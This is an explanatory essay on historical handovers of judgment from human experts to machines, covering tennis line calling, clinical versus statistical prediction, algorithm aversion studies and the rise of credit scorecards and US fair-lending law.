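# Historical cases where evaluative authority passed from human experts to machines

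## What it means for a machine to have the last word on a judgment

Evaluative authority is the recognised power to settle whether something is good, correct, safe or deserving, so that others act on the verdict. A loan officer who approves a mortgage has it, and so does a judge who sets a prison term. Over roughly the past century, machines have taken over some of this authority in several fields. Lenders rely on credit scores, many airliners carry software that limits what a pilot's commands can do, and chess players use computer programs to learn which move was best. Criminal courts have also tried statistical risk scores, but these have met much stronger resistance. A handover occurs when a field lets a machine settle a class of cases that human experts used to settle.

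Professional tennis took about twenty years to hand machines the decision on whether a ball landed in or out. Traditionally, a chair umpire and up to nine line umpires judged this by eye. In March 2006, at Key Biscayne in Florida, the men's tour first let players appeal to Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten linked cameras that reconstructs the path of the ball. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The officials call the ball without seeing the system's reading. Players have two or three challenges per set and lose one only if it fails. After a challenge, the reconstruction appears on a large screen and overrides the officials' call if the two differ. Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, for a ball 67 mm across.

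Live electronic line calling then replaced the line judges. The system announces every "out" almost instantly after the bounce. The ATP, which runs the men's tour, adopted it for all its events from 2025. Its research had found that fans and others in the sport cared most about accuracy and consistency. The ATP's decision compelled Wimbledon to follow, according to the BBC's *Wimbledon brings in electronic line calling for 2025*, and the tournament stopped using line judges after 147 years. One umpire argued for the change because machines don't feel pressure at five-all in the final set.

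### Advisory, default and binding verdicts

The standing of the machine's verdict changed most at each step. A person may ignore an advisory verdict. A default verdict stands unless a person overrules it, and no person on the spot can overrule a binding verdict. Before 2006, Hawk-Eye replays could inform television commentary and embarrass an umpire, but the umpire's call stood, so the machine's verdict was advisory at most.

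Under the challenge system, the machine's verdict became binding, but only when a player asked for it. Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026), written for a junior championship, makes the result of a review "final and not appealable" and keeps the original human call when the system cannot produce an answer. The human call was therefore the default verdict. Neither the challenge system nor live calling let the machine give a default verdict that a person could set aside, an arrangement that is common elsewhere. A bank uses this arrangement if its credit score decides each application unless an officer steps in. The officer's intervention is an override, a human decision to set aside the machine's verdict in a particular case.

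Live calling made every line call binding and abolished the challenge. Since 2026 Wimbledon has allowed players to request video review of some of the chair umpire's judgments, such as whether a ball bounced twice, but Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) confirms that they still cannot contest the machine's line calls. Twenty years earlier, players could appeal a human's line call to the machine.

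The chair umpire can still make line calls, but only when the system makes none. This happened by accident at Wimbledon on 6 July 2025, in a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Somebody switched off the system on part of one side of Centre Court for a game, and it missed three calls. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, did not know the system was off and called two of the balls himself. The third was a shot by Kartal that went long with Pavlyuchenkova a point from winning the game. Helwerth stopped play, made a phone call and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match. Under the rules quoted in the BBC's *'Human error'*, the umpire should have a point replayed only if he cannot determine where the ball landed.

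Accounts differ on why Helwerth did not decide. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had seen the ball out. The Associated Press' *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025) reports that Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, assumed he had not seen it properly. If Pavlyuchenkova is right, an official who had the authority to make the call and an opinion about it still preferred to wait for the machine. One incident is weak evidence, especially as he had made two calls unaided minutes before. Still, giving officials authority in the rules is of little use if they no longer expect to use it.

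Binding review affects people's verdicts even when nobody invokes it. Almog and colleagues used Hawk-Eye's records of where balls landed to compare tennis officials' original calls in 109 matches from before players could challenge with those in 589 matches from afterwards. Once review existed, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often for balls up to 20 mm inside it. Officials probably shifted toward calling "in" because reversing a wrong "out" call causes more trouble. The call has stopped a rally that should have continued, so the umpire must make a second ruling that players can dispute, whereas correcting a wrong "in" call usually just settles who won the point.

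Tournaments did not adopt review at random, so some other cause could contribute to this difference. But officials also adjusted within single matches. After a public reversal, their next close calls leaned away from the mistake just exposed. These results do not support the common worry that people grow careless once a machine can correct them. Within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

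### Doing the task better and judging how well others do it

A machine can outperform people before it has any authority over their judgments, as happened in tennis. Almog and colleagues could count the officials' mistakes from before 2006 only because Hawk-Eye was already recording the balls at some tournaments. The system could show that an umpire was wrong, but players on court could not appeal to it until a change in the rules gave it that authority.

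The French Open left the last word with umpires for much longer, even when television viewers could see an electronic system's call. In the fourth round in 2026, Casper Ruud had set point against João Fonseca at 8–7 in a tiebreak when a Fonseca forehand landed close to the line. The umpire inspected the mark in the clay and ruled the ball in, but the electronic system on television showed it out. The umpire's ruling stood, and Ruud lost the set and the match. Tournament director Amélie Mauresmo told the Associated Press (2026) that "the machine is not 100 percent reliable" on clay and that many players recognised this. National pride was also involved. Gilles Moretton, president of the French federation, called France the best country at providing officials, in Sky Sports' *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026*.

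It is hard to say which of the two readings was right. According to the WTA, which runs the women's tour, clay is the only surface on which the ball always leaves a visible mark, so players there seem to have their own evidence against the machine. But the mark is unreliable. *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), the ELC Authorisation Body's rules for approving such systems, explains that the impact can push aside clay the ball never touched and leave a mark larger than the true area of contact. An enlarged mark would make an "out" ball look in, which is consistent with what happened to Ruud, but a misreading by the cameras would explain it equally well. Clay does make disagreement visible, and the Tennis.com column *No ELC at Roland Garros?* traces the quarrel over machine calls on clay chiefly to the lack of any appeal against them.

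Those approval rules also show how a machine gains authority in a well-regulated field. For the highest grade, a system must pass accuracy tests, in which players hit balls close to the lines on request, and then several days of match play. Next come a shadow tournament and an audit of its reliability over matches from two events. Finally, it calls a live tournament with line umpires still on court as a back-up. Approval for hard courts does not extend to grass or clay. The governing bodies continue to monitor an approved system and record a "strike" against it when it falls short. Umpires cannot overrule the system's calls, but the governing bodies can withdraw its approval.

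In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Anicker (2025) uses the terms "weak agent" and "strong agent" to distinguish performing from judging. People treat a weak agent as having beliefs, plans and opinions because that is the easiest way to deal with it. A strong agent can also determine whose contributions count as competent. In the art world, for example, established artists, critics and collectors have this power, since their recognition largely makes someone an artist. Anicker studies chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997. On his account, players and programs continued to share the authority to judge moves for about twenty more years, until programs that had taught themselves the game left human players with nothing to add.

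Hawk-Eye fits this scheme imperfectly. Hardly anyone credits it with opinions, and Bolton insisted that it was not AI at all, but it has much of what makes an agent strong. In practice, its readings now define "in" and "out", and researchers measure umpires' skill by how far their calls depart from those readings. Hawk-Eye could overturn calls from 2006, but Almog and colleagues report that the sport did not use its figures to grade officials for the first couple of years. The second half of Anicker's definition, the power to set the standard of competence, is therefore what matters for evaluative authority, and a machine can have that power without seeming to have a mind.

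### Fact, prediction and value

Line calling is unusually well suited to machine judgment, because whether the ball touched the line is a fact that someone can check, and an official seldom knows anything relevant that the cameras miss. Many other verdicts involve a prediction. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must partly predict whether that person will return to court. Such verdicts usually also involve a choice of values, in this case how much risk to the public justifies detaining someone who has not been convicted.

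The difference matters because some kinds of question get more outcome feedback than others. Outcome feedback means later facts that show whether a verdict was right, such as a repaid loan or a won game. A prediction gets this feedback late and often only in part. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody will ever learn whether he would have returned to court, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A choice of values may get no feedback at all. Two people can agree on the exact chance that a defendant will abscond and still disagree about whether to release him, and no later event will prove either of them wrong.

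Even tennis provides less feedback on the machine's accuracy than it seems to. Almog and colleagues, following the ATP, treat Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, which is reasonable given its reported precision. But if its readings define the truth, match records cannot reveal its ordinary errors. Those can be detected only in separate accuracy tests, or when a ball lands so far out that everyone in the stadium can see it.

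The decisions surrounding a line call are not purely factual either. When a challenge overturned a wrong "out" call, the rules left the chair umpire to guess whether the player could have returned the ball had play continued. There was also a value judgment that better cameras could not settle, namely which kind of mistake is worse. Almog and colleagues calculated how the officials' shift towards calling close balls "in" affected the worth of the whole review system. If both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally bad and correcting one costs nothing, the shift justified spending about 32% more on review than a calculation that ignored it would. If a wrong "in" call does more than roughly four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the shift made review worth less.

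A machine that measures or predicts well may deserve trust on that part of a judgment. Its users may then let its verdict settle the choice of values too, without noticing that there was a choice to make.

### AI judges and the choice of cases

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write), that scores, ranks or approves the output or conduct of another. Developers use AI judges because models produce far more than people can read, and the verdicts can shape how they train a model and whether they release it. People already look to earlier handovers of judgment to machines for a guide to where reliance on AI leads. One reader of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared chess players who memorise a program's moves and struggle once the game departs from them with young programmers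 who were stuck as soon as their coding assistant failed.

Lending, aviation, board games and criminal sentencing are useful cases because trained people held the authority first in each, and each has a record long enough to show what followed. They also differ in what the machine has to judge. The result of a game quickly tests a chess program's advice. A credit score is mainly a prediction. Flight software enforces limits that engineers set in advance, and a criminal sentence combines a forecast about the offender with a view of what he deserves. Sentencing is also useful because the handover largely failed there, so one can ask what the other fields had that the courts lacked.

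The four cases are not a random sample. They leave out fields where nobody built a machine to make the judgments, and fields where one proved useless and was forgotten, so they cannot show how often handovers succeed. Anicker is similarly careful about chess, which he calls a "model case", meaning that it helps reveal how things are connected but is not typical. He says chess was unusual in two ways. Its players and public value human play for its own sake, so people kept playing after they lost their authority over the game, and its rating system left no room to dispute whether humans or machines were stronger. A patient waiting for a diagnosis cares little about human judgment for its own sake, and many professions have no comparable rating system.

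## Statistical formulas against clinical experts, 1928 to today

Even without a rating system, researchers can compare professionals with a statistical formula by having both predict the same outcomes. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first such comparison to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study by Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Parole releases a prisoner under supervision before the sentence ends, so a parole board has to predict who will break the conditions.

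Burgess examined the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons. He sorted them by 21 facts, including type of offence and nationality, and noted which groups had violated parole less often than average. A man got one point for each such group he belonged to. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the table for 1,000 of the men. Only 1.5% of those with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four. Three prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's prospects. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

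The table described the same men whose records were used to set its points, so it probably looked better than it would have on new cases. Grove and Meehl think the effect is negligible in so large a sample. In a 1935 federal study, however, scores matched violation rates closely among 5,683 prisoners but erratically among 2,838 who left prison in the following six months.

Illinois began giving its parole board such scores in 1933, as advice. The board also had a psychiatrist's report and a hearing with the prisoner, and Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, warned against using the scores "too mechanically". He reported that violations at one prison had fallen 24.4% below what the table predicted, and credited the board's choices and better supervision. The table may also have been getting old. Later studies that Schuessler reviews found that Illinois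 parolees of the late 1930s and early 1940s also violated less often than their scores predicted. Across 22 published tables, scores reduced prediction errors by an average of only 16%, compared with assuming that everyone would do what the majority did. Outpredicting the psychiatrists evidently did not require much accuracy. In 1955, Illinois was still the only state that kept such tables up to date for use in parole decisions.

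The psychologist Paul Meehl turned these scattered contests into a general challenge with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished the facts used in a prediction from the method of combining them, which the professions tended to confuse. In clinical prediction a person combines the facts in their head, while statistical prediction uses a fixed rule. Either method can use subjective judgments as facts. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, the formula's inputs included psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character, yet the formula correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

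Meehl found about 20 comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas. He counted only one as a win for the clinicians, and its statistics later turned out to be inflated. In all the others, the formula did at least as well. In one of these, counsellors predicted college grades using test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview with each student. A formula using only an aptitude score and high school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

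### How a simple sum can beat the person who chose the cues

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asks how one should compare two applicants to graduate school. The first has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, and a college grade average of 3.3. The second has 680 and 3.7. Before adding such different numbers, one converts each to a standard score by subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants spread around that average. Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then:

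- First applicant: (750 − 650)/75 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53
- Second applicant: (680 − 650)/75 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

The second applicant ranks higher. This sum gives both cues equal weight, whereas regression, the standard statistical method, finds the weights that would have best predicted past students' results. If regression gave the test double weight, the totals would be 1.87 and 1.60, and the first applicant would rank higher.

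Weights can therefore decide a close case, but they matter less over a whole pool of applicants. For example, one sum of two cues might double the first cue, while another doubles the second. If the cues are unrelated, the two sums still have a correlation of 0.80, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93.

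Dawes called a formula "improper" if its weights were not the best available. To test how bad the weights could get, he and a colleague, Corrigan, built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five data sets, fixing only whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction. One set used artificial shapes with invented values. The other four concerned real people, and the correlations between predictions and outcomes were as follows.

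| What was predicted | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

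To imitate a judge, a researcher finds the weights that best reproduce the judge's verdicts and applies them to every case. The resulting formula contains no information about how the cases turned out, yet on average it predicted outcomes more accurately than the judges did. People give the same cue different weight from case to case, and a formula with fixed weights removes that variation. But random weights did about as well as the imitation, so the judges' particular weights added little. Dawes and Corrigan had concluded that a good forecaster needs only to pick the right variables "and then know how to add". People contributed by choosing the relevant facts and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

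Some of these comparisons are weak tests of expertise. The judges who predicted grades were graduate students, and the admissions committee's .19 is based on only 23 cases. The psychiatric study is a better test because 29 clinical psychologists took part. Five of them beat equal weights and none beat regression. In another study, expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded predicted survival.

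Bankers did best among the experts. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios they had asked for to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than the formulas built to imitate them, although a reanalysis found that the formulas did better. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

Dawes's most memorable formula subtracts a couple's rate of arguments from its rate of lovemaking. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more. However, keeping count can influence the outcome, as when one woman decided to divorce after seeing her tally.

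### Half the contests were draws

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest test of Meehl's claim in this literature, is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. In every study the clinicians had at least the information the formula used, and in most they had more.

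Grove and Meehl had summarised the results four years earlier. They counted one method as better only if its lead was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

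Grove and Meehl call this record almost 100% consistent, which is true only if ties count in the formula's favor. Their practical reason for counting ties this way was cost. Meehl once calculated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That might persuade a hospital manager, but a psychiatrist who does as well as the formula has little reason to hand over the decision.

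The meta-analysis also showed that formulas with fitted weights did best and simple sums of raw scores did less well. This qualifies Dawes's enthusiasm for crude weights, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because he had insisted on standardising the cues first.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself made the best argument for the experts. Suppose a formula gives a 0.84 probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The formula does not account for this fact, so following its prediction would be absurd. Such facts are individually rare, but there are many kinds, so together they could affect a good number of cases.

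Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that clinicians can generalise from it. Suppose a clinician and a formula agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions. They are equally accurate on those 80, so any difference comes from the other 20, where exactly one of them is right each time. A clinician who was right in 12 of the 20 would finish four cases ahead. Clinicians seldom finish ahead, so their departures from the formula must tend to be wrong.

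That conclusion is a little too strong. Where the clinician and the formula were about equally accurate, each must have been right in about half of their disagreements. A disagreement also isn't always an override, since the clinician may never have seen the formula's answer, or may have weighed the same facts inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that disagreements caused by inconsistent weighing could hide a smaller number of overrides that do help. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised overruling a formula only for something close to a literal broken leg, where both the fact and its effect on the outcome are certain.

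There is also evidence against people adjusting a formula's answer once they have seen it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites several studies in which people's adjustments to statistical forecasts often made them worse. Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer* describes a similar pattern in cases ranging from psychiatric diagnosis to chess players overruling their programs. People do better with an algorithm's help than without it, but the algorithm alone usually does better still.

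Overrides are more valuable when the machinery itself breaks. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* describes how John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, took manual control when a fault in his capsule's automatic steering began wasting fuel. He tried the automatic system again for re-entry, found it worked, and corrected it only slightly. On the next orbital flight, Scott Carpenter left the manual and automatic systems running together for ten minutes and ran out of fuel.

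### Why better accuracy did not move authority

By the 1990s, studies had favoured formulas for nearly seventy years, but most professionals still made predictions by judgment. The people who decided whether to adopt a formula were often those who would lose authority to it, or their colleagues. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to select applicants, and all four used it only for a first screening. He also saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor give up a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though it had outperformed the clinicians in tests.

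Clinicians also got poor feedback on how their own judgments turned out. An admissions officer sees accepted students do well, partly because the programme is good, and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. People also remember their successes better than their failures. Grove and Meehl pointed out that a trainee or clerk could tally a clinic's correct and incorrect judgments during normal work, but few clinicians had any reason to ask for one.

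The formulas' accuracy was also modest. When Dawes reported that a formula's predictions correlated at .4 with students' later ratings and the admissions committee's at .2, a dean replied that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation against the committee's 4%, and that much of the rest might be unpredictable. He was right about the comparison, but a method that leaves 84% of the variation unexplained will make many visible mistakes. And a doctor who knows that a formula is more accurate on average still doesn't know whether the formula or her own judgment is right about the patient in front of her.

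Many clinicians objected that statistics describe groups, whereas clinicians treat individuals. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone facing a dangerous operation would want to know how often it works, and would be alarmed by a surgeon who refused to say because every patient is unique. Their reply shows that group figures are relevant to one person, but it doesn't settle whether a prisoner deserves a hearing before a board that already has his score, which is a question of value.

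Insurance companies were more willing than clinics to defer to statistics. According to Grove and Meehl, when an examining doctor's recommendation conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the statistics. This difference is probably due in large part to the fact that insurers pay for their own mistakes and routinely count them, while clinics usually do neither.

Formulas could also win acceptance for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In 1970 Dawes proposed a points system for dividing fellowship cuts among university departments, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because making the cuts by intuition had proved politically and ethically impossible. In Denver, police and civil liberties groups were fighting over a new type of bullet. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them, had ballistics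 experts rate the bullets on each point, and weighted the points equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The city council accepted the bullet that scored highest. With no outcome to predict, each formula offered a rule that opposing sides could accept, although equal weighting was itself a choice of values.

### What happens when people see a formula err

The hospital in Ann Arbor abandoned its formula because of obvious errors, and later experiments suggest that this reaction is common. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone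 then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

Across the studies, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The participants were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, so the results are better evidence of a general tendency than of how an experienced doctor would behave.

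Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, which seems to contradict the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. They pointed out that those experiments tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though others often cite them as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general. Both findings can be true, since Dietvorst and colleagues had suggested that people may trust an algorithm until they have experience of it. If so, a machine's authority is most easily lost after its first visible mistakes, whatever its overall record.

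People are more willing to use an imperfect model when they can adjust its forecasts slightly. In the first of the 2016 experiments, 288 people predicted students' scores on a mathematics test and could choose to use a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. They moved the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average, and people with the option to adjust made smaller errors than those without it. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. Evidently, a right to override a machine can lead people to accept it even when that right gives them almost no influence over its verdicts.

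Whether people use an algorithm also depends on which method they start with. In a preliminary study by Dietvorst, people who began with their own judgment tended to compare the algorithm with the accuracy they needed for a bonus, rather than with their own less accurate forecasts. People were substantially more likely to use the algorithm, and their forecasts improved, when it was the default and they had to say what would make them switch to their own judgment.

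## How credit scores replaced the loan officer's judgment, 1941 to 2026

Consumer lenders gave statistical formulas the authority that clinics and universities mostly denied them. In the first half of the twentieth century, a loan officer decided who could borrow, usually after interviewing the applicant and checking with employers and earlier creditors. Writers on credit summed up what the officer looked for as the "three C's": character (willingness to repay), capacity (an income large and steady enough to do so), and capital (what the applicant already owned). Lenders also considered collateral, the property they could seize if payments stopped. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) notes that officers' decisions were inconsistent and difficult to manage because officers differed in experience and in how they weighed each risk.

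The economist David Durand (1941), in *Scope and Purpose of the Study*, reported an early statistical study of these judgments. He asked 126 bankers which factors, apart from income, they considered important. Their answers varied widely, partly because they used different words for similar things. Stable employment was the highest-scoring single item, followed by past payment record and then character and reputation. Durand also collected data on about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders and compared the borrowers who had repaid with those who had not. At two personal finance companies, for instance, borrowers earning under $100 a month accounted for 17.7% of the bad loans and 13.8% of the good ones, a ratio of 1.3.

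*Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand, 1941) found almost no tendency for cash-loan borrowers with higher incomes to repay more reliably, although lenders believed income mattered much more. Durand did not advise lenders to ignore income. He suspected that they had already turned away nearly everyone who earned too little, leaving only applicants with adequate incomes.

From the late 1950s, a Californian company, Fair Isaac, turned this kind of comparison into a product. Its founders, the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac, sold lenders scorecards, tables that assign points to facts about an applicant, which add up to a credit score. The company worked out the points from a sample of each lender's past loans. *Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring* (Stanton, 1999) reports that finance companies began to use scoring in the 1960s, and that retailers and credit card companies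 followed. Lenders were slow to accept scoring at first, but by the 1970s most national lenders used it widely.

### A scorecard worked through

Suppose a lender has made 21,000 loans, of which 20,000 were good and 1,000 bad, so the odds of repayment are 20 to 1. The lender knows three facts about each borrower. The invented figures below show the share of good loans and the share of bad loans with each answer.

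| Fact about the borrower | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years in present job | 20% | 40% | −20 |
| Two years or more in present job | 80% | 60% | +8 |
| No bank account | 15% | 30% | −20 |
| Bank account | 85% | 70% | +6 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | 10% | 40% | −40 |
| Missed no payment in the past year | 90% | 60% | +12 |

Short employment is twice as common among bad loans as among good ones, so it halves the odds of repayment. A missed payment is four times as common, so it divides them by four. Multiplying and dividing odds is awkward for a clerk at a counter. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the scorecard uses them to make each doubling of the odds worth 20 points:

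- Points for a fact = 20 × log₂(share of good loans ÷ share of bad loans)
- Score = 200 + the applicant's points = 200 + 20 × log₂(odds of repayment ÷ 20)

A score of 200 thus means the average odds of 20 to 1, a score of 220 means 40 to 1, and a score of 180 means 10 to 1. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The score equals 113.6 plus 28.9 times the log-odds of repayment.

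Two hypothetical applicants, Anna and Ben, have each been in their jobs for six years. Anna has no bank account but has missed no payments, so her score is 200 + 8 − 20 + 12 = 200. Her odds of repaying are 20 to 1, which means a 4.8% chance of default. Ben has an account but missed a payment last spring, so his score is 200 + 8 + 6 − 40 = 174. His odds of repaying are about 8 to 1, which means about an 11% chance of default.

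Adding the points is right only if the facts are unrelated to one another among good borrowers and among bad ones. If people who have just changed jobs also tend to lack bank accounts, the table counts part of the same weakness twice. Modern scorecards avoid this by using regression to set all the points at once. They also draw on more facts. When the Federal Reserve Board built its own model for its 2007 report, it started with 312 items from people's credit records and kept 19.

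The lender decides who gets a loan by setting a cut-off score based on profit. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000, the lender breaks even at odds of ten repaid loans to one default, so the cut-off is 180. On average it would make about $48 by lending to someone with Anna's score and lose about $21 by lending to someone with Ben's. If the lender's own borrowing costs rise and a repaid loan earns only $50, the break-even odds become 20 to 1 and the cut-off rises to 200. Anna is then on the borderline, although she is no riskier than before.

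Ben has a fair complaint, because eight out of nine people with his score would repay. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, made this objection in the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003). In his deliberately extreme example, 30,000 of 100,000 applicants score below a cut-off of 620. They include all 3,000 future defaulters, but also 27,000 people who would have repaid. Bradford asked whether the law should forbid a scoring system that disproportionately rejects minorities unless most of the people it rejects would default. With the profit figures above, such a rule would force the lender to accept many applicants who would probably repay but on whom it still expected to lose money. The profit calculation doesn't settle how many such people a society should let lenders refuse, or from which groups, because that is a choice of values.

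### How the law came to favour the scorecard

American law began to address credit scoring because human lenders discriminated. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) recounts testimony to Congress that lenders required single women to find a man to co-sign their mortgages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as later amended, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or, with some exceptions, age.

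Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognises two kinds of credit assessment. The first is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and any other assessment is classed as judgmental, even if a computer program makes it. *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014) sets out the conditions for the first kind. The lender must derive the system from a statistical analysis of people who applied within a reasonable preceding period. The system must serve a legitimate business purpose, such as limiting losses from default. Its developers must build and validate it by accepted statistical methods, and the lender must periodically recheck it against its own data and adjust it if it no longer predicts well.

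Regulation B never required lenders to use a scorecard, and passing its test brought them little direct benefit. A lender whose system passes may give points for age, provided that it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* (2004) explained to bankers who asked about mortgage software that the test hardly matters if a system ignores age.

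Its indirect effect was probably greater. Courts and regulators came to recognise claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group. The claimant first shows the unequal effect, the lender gives a business justification, and the claimant may then show that a less discriminatory method would have served the lender as well. A lender with a validated scorecard has its justification on file, and so has much more to show than one that relies on its officers' experience. As of 2022, Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful challenge to credit scores on this ground.

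Loan officers kept some discretion to override the score, but doing so now created a legal risk that following the score did not. In 1999, the Department of Justice settled a case with Deposit Guaranty Bank, whose loan officers had been free to approve applicants who failed the score and refuse applicants who passed. A lawyer for the American Bankers Association, writing in the San Francisco Fed series, attributed the violation to those overrides and not to the scoring model. The bank's successor limited officers' authority to override the score and reviewed their overrides.

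### The duty to give reasons

A refused applicant in the United States can also find out why. The lender must normally give its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B requires the principal reasons to be specific, so the lender can't say only that the applicant didn't meet the required score or its internal standards.

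A points table makes this easy. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare an applicant's points for each fact with the average for all applicants and report the largest shortfalls. In the example above, the average applicant gets about 6 points for payment history and Ben gets −40. He is above average on the other two facts, so his letter should cite the missed payment. Lenders that buy Fair Isaac's scores receive up to four such reasons with each score, in order of importance.

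Ben learns from these reasons which fact lowered his score, but the lender doesn't have to say how many points he lost for it or why it predicts default. He can still use the reasons to catch an error. If the lender cites missed payments and he never missed one, he will know that his file is wrong. The reasons also give him something to change before he applies again. An officer who refused Ben on a general impression of his character could not have given him a specific fact to dispute or change.

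Lenders have the same duty to give accurate reasons for their decisions whatever model they use, but machine-learning models make those reasons harder to produce. These models find complicated patterns in data without a person specifying them, and the effect of a missed payment may depend on dozens of other facts. The lender then has to estimate how much each fact contributed, and different methods can rank the reasons differently.

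### From the lender's own files to a national score

Fair Isaac built each of its early scorecards for one lender's customers. In 1989 the company introduced a general-purpose score, now known as FICO, which it calculated entirely from the records of credit bureaus, companies that collect lenders' reports on how people handle their debts. Any lender could buy the score for almost any adult, even if the lender had no history of its own loans. The score predicted the chance that a borrower would fall behind on a consumer loan within two years.

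This changed what lenders meant by character. Durand's bankers had valued past payment record highly, but his loan files did not contain it. The bureau score was based almost entirely on that record. Lenders no longer counted an officer's impression of an applicant's honesty or anything a local banker might know about the applicant's family or employer. But they could now judge people hundreds of miles from their nearest branch and look for good customers among their competitors' borrowers.

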